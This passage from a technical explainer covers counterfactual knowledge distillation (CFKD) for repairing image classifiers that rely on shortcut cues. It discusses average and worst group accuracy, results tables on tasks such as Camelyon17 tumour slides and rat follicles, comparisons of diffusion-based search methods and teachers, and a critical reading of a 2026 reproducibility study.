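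Retraining on the edited slides can provide evidence that a simple comparison of accuracies cannot, because these slides are meant to differ from the originals only in colour. An improvement on real slides therefore links the mistakes to colour. But accuracy can also rise because the classifier saw more images or because the people who labelled them added new information. Cooke and colleagues' retraining with RoentMod images, for example, could not separate these causes.

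### Average group accuracy

Ordinary accuracy hardly registers a repair, because images in which the cue and the label disagree are rare. Researchers therefore divide the test images into four groups, one for each combination of class and cue, and calculate

AGA = ¼ (Acc₁ + Acc₂ + Acc₃ + Acc₄)

where AGA is the *average group accuracy* and each Acc is the share of one group that the classifier gets right. If the cue agrees with the label in 98% of images, a classifier that uses only the cue has an ordinary accuracy of 98%. Its AGA is 50%, because it gets two groups entirely right and the other two entirely wrong. The *worst group accuracy* (WGA) is the lowest of the four figures, which is 0% in this example.

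### Counterfactual knowledge distillation

Bender, Anders and colleagues (2023) introduced a systematic form of this repair in *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation*. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unrelated signals.) The method, CFKD, needs a trained classifier, a counterfactual search method and a *teacher*, which can be a person or another network. In the version that Bender and colleagues published in October 2025, it works as follows:

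1. For each training image x with label y, generate a class counterfactual x′.
2. Ask the teacher whether the feature that defines the class has really changed.
3. If it has not, x′ is a *false counterfactual*. Add it to the training data with the original label y. Otherwise discard it.
4. Retrain the classifier on the enlarged data.
5. Generate counterfactuals for the validation images and calculate the *feedback accuracy*, the share that the teacher accepts as true.
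6. Repeat for a set number of rounds and keep the version of the classifier with the highest feedback accuracy.

In the tumour example, the search might change the classifier's prediction for a slide from benign to malignant by altering only the slide's colours. The teacher still labels the tissue benign, so the slide joins the small group of benign slides with hospital B's colours. The 2023 version also kept true counterfactuals, with their new labels. Delzer and Bender explain that these mostly belong to groups that are already large, so adding them would preserve the imbalance.

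The search also has to go some way past the decision boundary, because retraining on images right at the boundary would hardly move it. The 2023 version continued until the classifier was 80% confident in the new class.

CFKD uses feedback accuracy because the validation images usually contain the same correlation as the training data, so ordinary validation accuracy would favour a classifier that relies on the shortcut. But feedback accuracy depends on the search method. If the generator always changes the colours and the tissue together, the teacher will accept every counterfactual. Feedback accuracy will then be 100%, CFKD will add no images to the training data, and the classifier will still rely on the shortcut.

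### Results on five data sets

Bender and colleagues tested CFKD with SCE, their own diffusion-based search method, on five tasks:

- **Square:** judge the brightness of a small square, with the brightness of the background as the planted shortcut.
- **Smiling:** recognise a smile, with the opacity of a copyright tag as the planted shortcut.
- **Blond:** recognise blond hair, with the person's sex as the confound.
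- **Camelyon17:** recognise breast cancer metastases in tissue slides, with the hospital as the confound.
- **Follicles:** tell growing from primordial follicles in the ovaries of rats.

The first four each used 1,000 images, with a correlation of 0.96 between cue and label. That put 490 images in each of the two common groups and 10 in each of the two rare ones.

The follicle images come from a test of whether chemicals harm the ovaries of female offspring. A primordial follicle has a single layer of granulosa cells around the egg cell, whereas a growing one has more than one. Growing follicles tend to be larger, but size does not define the stage. Of the 1,507 images, 776 show small primordial follicles, 459 large growing ones, 155 large primordial ones and 117 small growing ones. A rule based on size alone would classify 82% of the images correctly.

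The 2023 work revealed the shortcut. Heatmaps for a follicle detector did not show the expected focus on cell layers, but they also did not show what the detector used instead. Counterfactuals then turned primordial follicles into growing ones by enlarging them, much as in Dombrowski and colleagues' example of circles and squares. The comparison with heatmaps is not entirely fair, however, because the counterfactuals explained a new classifier, trained on images with everything outside the follicle blacked out, which may have made size easier to use.

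The table gives AGA in per cent before and after each correction. DiffAug alters training images with the same diffusion model as CFKD, but without taking the classifier into account. Group-DRO gives more weight to groups with high error, and DFR retrains only the last layer on a balanced subset. P-ClArC and RR-ClArC both find the direction in the network's features that corresponds to the cue. P-ClArC removes that direction, while RR-ClArC penalises the classifier for responding to it.

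| Task | No correction | DiffAug | Group-DRO | DFR | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 51.1 | 54.9 | 61.3 | 52.1 | 78.6 | 78.6 | 94.5 |
| Smiling | 51.3 | 63.1 | 56.3 | 53.0 | 65.9 | 68.7 | 79.6 |
| Blond | 72.7 | 72.7 | 73.0 | 77.5 | 74.4 | 74.5 | 79.1 |
| Camelyon17 | 55.3 | 55.3 | 72.6 | 71.9 | 72.1 | 81.3 | 78.7 |
| Follicles | 65.9 | 65.9 | 79.2 | 73.3 | 76.6 | 79.8 | 83.9 |

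CFKD did best on every task except Camelyon17, where it raised AGA from 55.3% to 78.7% and RR-ClArC reached 81.3%. The DiffAug column, which gives results for undirected changes to the images, helps show how much of the improvement comes from targeting the classifier's weakness. Undirected changes achieved little or nothing on four of the tasks, but on Smiling they gained 11.8 points, compared with 28.3 for CFKD. A ten-point gain on Smiling would therefore be weak evidence that the counterfactuals had found the tag.

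CFKD also worked on Square and Smiling when the correlation was perfect, which left the rare groups empty. DFR and RR-ClArC cannot run in that case because they need examples from those groups. CFKD improved the classifiers even when the training data contained no planted correlation, which Bender and colleagues attribute to the teacher's knowledge of other, unknown confounds. A rise in AGA after retraining therefore does not prove that the suspected cue was the problem. The auditor should repair a reference model in the same way and check that the audited classifier gains more than the reference, particularly in the groups where cue and label disagree.

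The improvement was smaller for classifiers built on UNI, a pathology foundation model. With a linear classifier on top of UNI's features, AGA on Camelyon17 rose from 70.6% to 75.2%. When the researchers fine-tuned UNI as well, it rose from 67.9% to 70.6%.

Repeating the counterfactual search after the repair is a further check. In Bender and colleagues' examples, the search changed the size of the follicles before the repair and the cells inside them afterward. On Square, it changed the background before the repair and the small square afterward. These are selected examples, but an auditor could count such changes over a whole test set.

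### The choice of search method

Bender and colleagues repeated the repair with three other diffusion-based search methods:

| Task | No correction | ACE | DiME | FastDiME | SCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 51.1 | 51.1 | 51.1 | 88.1 | 94.5 |
| Smiling | 51.4 | 79.4 | 62.1 | 60.6 | 79.6 |
| Camelyon17 | 55.3 | 55.3 | 48.4 | 50.8 | 78.7 |

On Camelyon17, only SCE repaired the classifier. ACE made no difference, and DiME and FastDiME made it worse. On Smiling, all four methods raised AGA, but DiME and FastDiME did no better than DiffAug's 63.1%, so their gains are not evidence that they found the tag.

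Bender and colleagues blame the older methods' failures on a bias towards features that cover few pixels, searches that fail to converge, and a lack of variety. ACE's results fit the first explanation well, since it matched SCE when the cue was a small tag in a corner but failed when the cue was the background or the colour of the whole slide. On Square, however, ACE may have failed to converge, since it flipped only 3.4% of such images in Bender and colleagues' earlier paper on SCE.

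That paper helps to distinguish between the explanations for the results on the tumour slides, although its experiment differed somewhat. DiME flipped the classifier on 93% of the slides, so failure to converge was not its problem. Its dominant rate, which falls below 100% when a method changes the dominant feature too rarely, was only 2.1%, which suggests that it was changing the wrong thing. FastDiME's dominant rate was 64.5%, almost the same as SCE's 64.8%, so a bias towards small features cannot explain why it did worse than SCE. Its counterfactuals were less varied (a diversity score of 0.08, against 0.34 for SCE), and only 60% of its flips passed a retest on an imitation of the classifier, compared with 100% for SCE.

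If a counterfactual is an adversarial example, the teacher correctly gives it the original label, since nothing relevant has changed. Training on it makes the classifier robust to a meaningless pattern but leaves the shortcut in place. If the search changes the cue and the true feature together, the image moves from one common group to the other, and the rare groups gain no examples. Bender and colleagues chose SCE partly to avoid changing both together. SCE could apparently change the cue separately even though, by Delzer and Bender's account, its diffusion model was trained on the same confounded images as the classifier.

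The comparison looks more stable in a single table than it is. The group has published similar tests in three papers, including Bender and Morik's paper on DiDAE. The next table compares them by *gain*, the percentage of the original error that the repair removes. The October 2025 values are calculated from the AGA figures above.

| Search method | Square, SCE paper | Square, October 2025 | Square, DiDAE paper | Camelyon17, SCE paper | Camelyon17, October 2025 |
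|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 7.0 | 0.0 |
| DiME | 9.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | −3.8 | −15.4 |
| FastDiME | −3.3 | 75.7 | 8.8 | 16.3 | −10.1 |
| SCE | 93.4 | 88.8 | 88.8 | 22.0 | 52.3 |

SCE comes first every time, but FastDiME's gain on Square ranges from −3.3 to 75.7. Different set-ups may explain some of this variation, but they are less likely to explain the drop from 75.7 to 8.8, because Bender and Morik say they followed the October protocol. The same group designed SCE and may know how to tune it better than competing methods. An independent team would need to repeat the comparison before anyone relied on the exact ranking.

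Even so, the results show the risk of auditing with a single search method. An auditor who used ACE, DiME or FastDiME on the tumour classifier would have seen no improvement from retraining and might have concluded that it had no shortcut, although it was failing badly in the rare groups. Combining two of these older methods would not have helped, because all three failed on the slides. It is better to choose methods with different weaknesses, and to check first that each can repair a classifier with a planted cue of similar size and extent to the suspected one.

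### The teacher

Most of these experiments used an *oracle teacher*, a second network trained on data without the confound. They added a counterfactual to the training data only if the teacher and the audited classifier predicted different classes for it.

An oracle makes experiments easy to run and repeat, but an auditor will rarely have one. The 2023 paper calls the oracle unsuitable for real use, because anyone with the unconfounded data should train the classifier on it directly. The oracle also complicates the comparison with other methods. Bender and colleagues argue that CFKD was at a disadvantage because its competitors received perfect group labels, but CFKD received the judgement of a network trained on better data, which may be more useful than group labels. A fairer test would give every method the same amount of expert labelling time.

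The comparison of search methods partly addresses this objection. ACE had the same kind of teacher as SCE but did not improve the classifier on Camelyon17, so an oracle teacher is not enough unless the counterfactuals expose the right weakness.

Bender and colleagues compared teachers only on Square, with a weaker correlation of 0.6. The oracle improved the classifier most. A person who judged pairs of images also improved it, as did an automatic teacher that checked whether the changes fell mainly inside a mask of the relevant features. A random teacher, which kept or discarded counterfactuals with equal probability, reduced the classifier's performance to chance.

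They take this as proof that the teacher's knowledge matters, and not just the extra images. The result does show that wrong feedback can ruin a classifier, but a random teacher is too harsh a control because it adds true counterfactuals under labels that are now wrong. A more informative control would keep the oracle's correct labels but use edits that ignore the audited classifier. If those edits repaired the classifier just as well, the improvement would not show whether the counterfactuals had found its shortcut.

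How well people judge squares is also weak evidence of how well they would judge tumours. The expert must know the task well enough to classify unusual images, and must not share the classifier's mistake. Someone who has learned to judge follicles by size would approve the counterfactuals that should expose the shortcut. Reviewing the images also takes a long time. Delzer and Bender generated four counterfactuals for each of 1,000 images, and one person would need about eleven hours to review them at ten seconds per pair. The 2023 paper proposes grouping similar changes so that an expert can reject a group at once, much as DiDAE lets a reviewer judge whole directions.

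### The 2026 reproducibility study

In April 2026, Delzer and Bender published a wider comparison of CFKD, RR-ClArC, P-ClArC, Group-DRO and DFR, which they present as a reproducibility study. The study is not independent, because Sidney Bender is the first author of the papers that introduced CFKD and SCE, and Ole Delzer co-authored the October 2025 paper. For the five tasks in that paper, the study's AGA figures for CFKD match the paper's to the decimal, so they appear to be the same results rather than new measurements.

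In the original *symmetric* data, each class has its own usual cue. The study adds *asymmetric* versions of every task except Follicles, with the cue evenly split within one class but nearly constant in the other. CFKD had the highest AGA in six of the nine settings and came second in two.

CFKD's average group accuracy (AGA) of 78.7% on symmetric Camelyon17 hides a much lower worst group accuracy (WGA). CFKD raised WGA from 9.2% to 45.9%, so the repaired classifier still misclassified more than half of its worst group. RR-ClArC reached a WGA of 68.7%, P-ClArC 62.6% and Group-DRO 53.9%.

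The follicle results also look less decisive. The uncorrected classifier's AGA is 72.5% in the study, compared with 65.9% in October, which reduces CFKD's improvement from 18 points to 11.4. DFR now reaches 82.7%, just behind CFKD's 83.9%. Only a tenth of the follicle images are in the test set, so it probably contains about 12 small growing follicles. Classifying one more of them correctly would raise AGA by about two points, more than the 1.2-point gap between CFKD and DFR.

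Delzer and Bender's case for CFKD is stronger when nobody has labelled the cue. The other four methods need such labels, which Delzer and Bender tried to obtain by clustering heatmaps with SpRAy. SpRAy worked reliably only on Square and produced no usable labels for Blond. With SpRAy's labels, RR-ClArC's AGA on Follicles fell from 79.8% to 68.8%, below that of the uncorrected classifier. Choosing among candidate models was also difficult because the validation data for most tasks contained only two images from each rare group. CFKD avoids both problems by relying on the teacher, although here the teacher was again an oracle.

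On asymmetric Camelyon17, CFKD failed to improve accuracy. It left AGA at 75.4% and lowered WGA from 42.1% to 36.2%, while DFR, P-ClArC and Group-DRO all raised AGA to between 81% and 82%. Delzer and Bender inspected the counterfactuals and found nothing obviously wrong. Some changed the structure of the cells and others mainly the colour, as one would expect from a classifier that uses both. They could not explain the failure, and note that judging such images properly would take a pathologist. An auditor who sees a suspicious change in colour should therefore not dismiss it just because retraining on the images brings no improvement.
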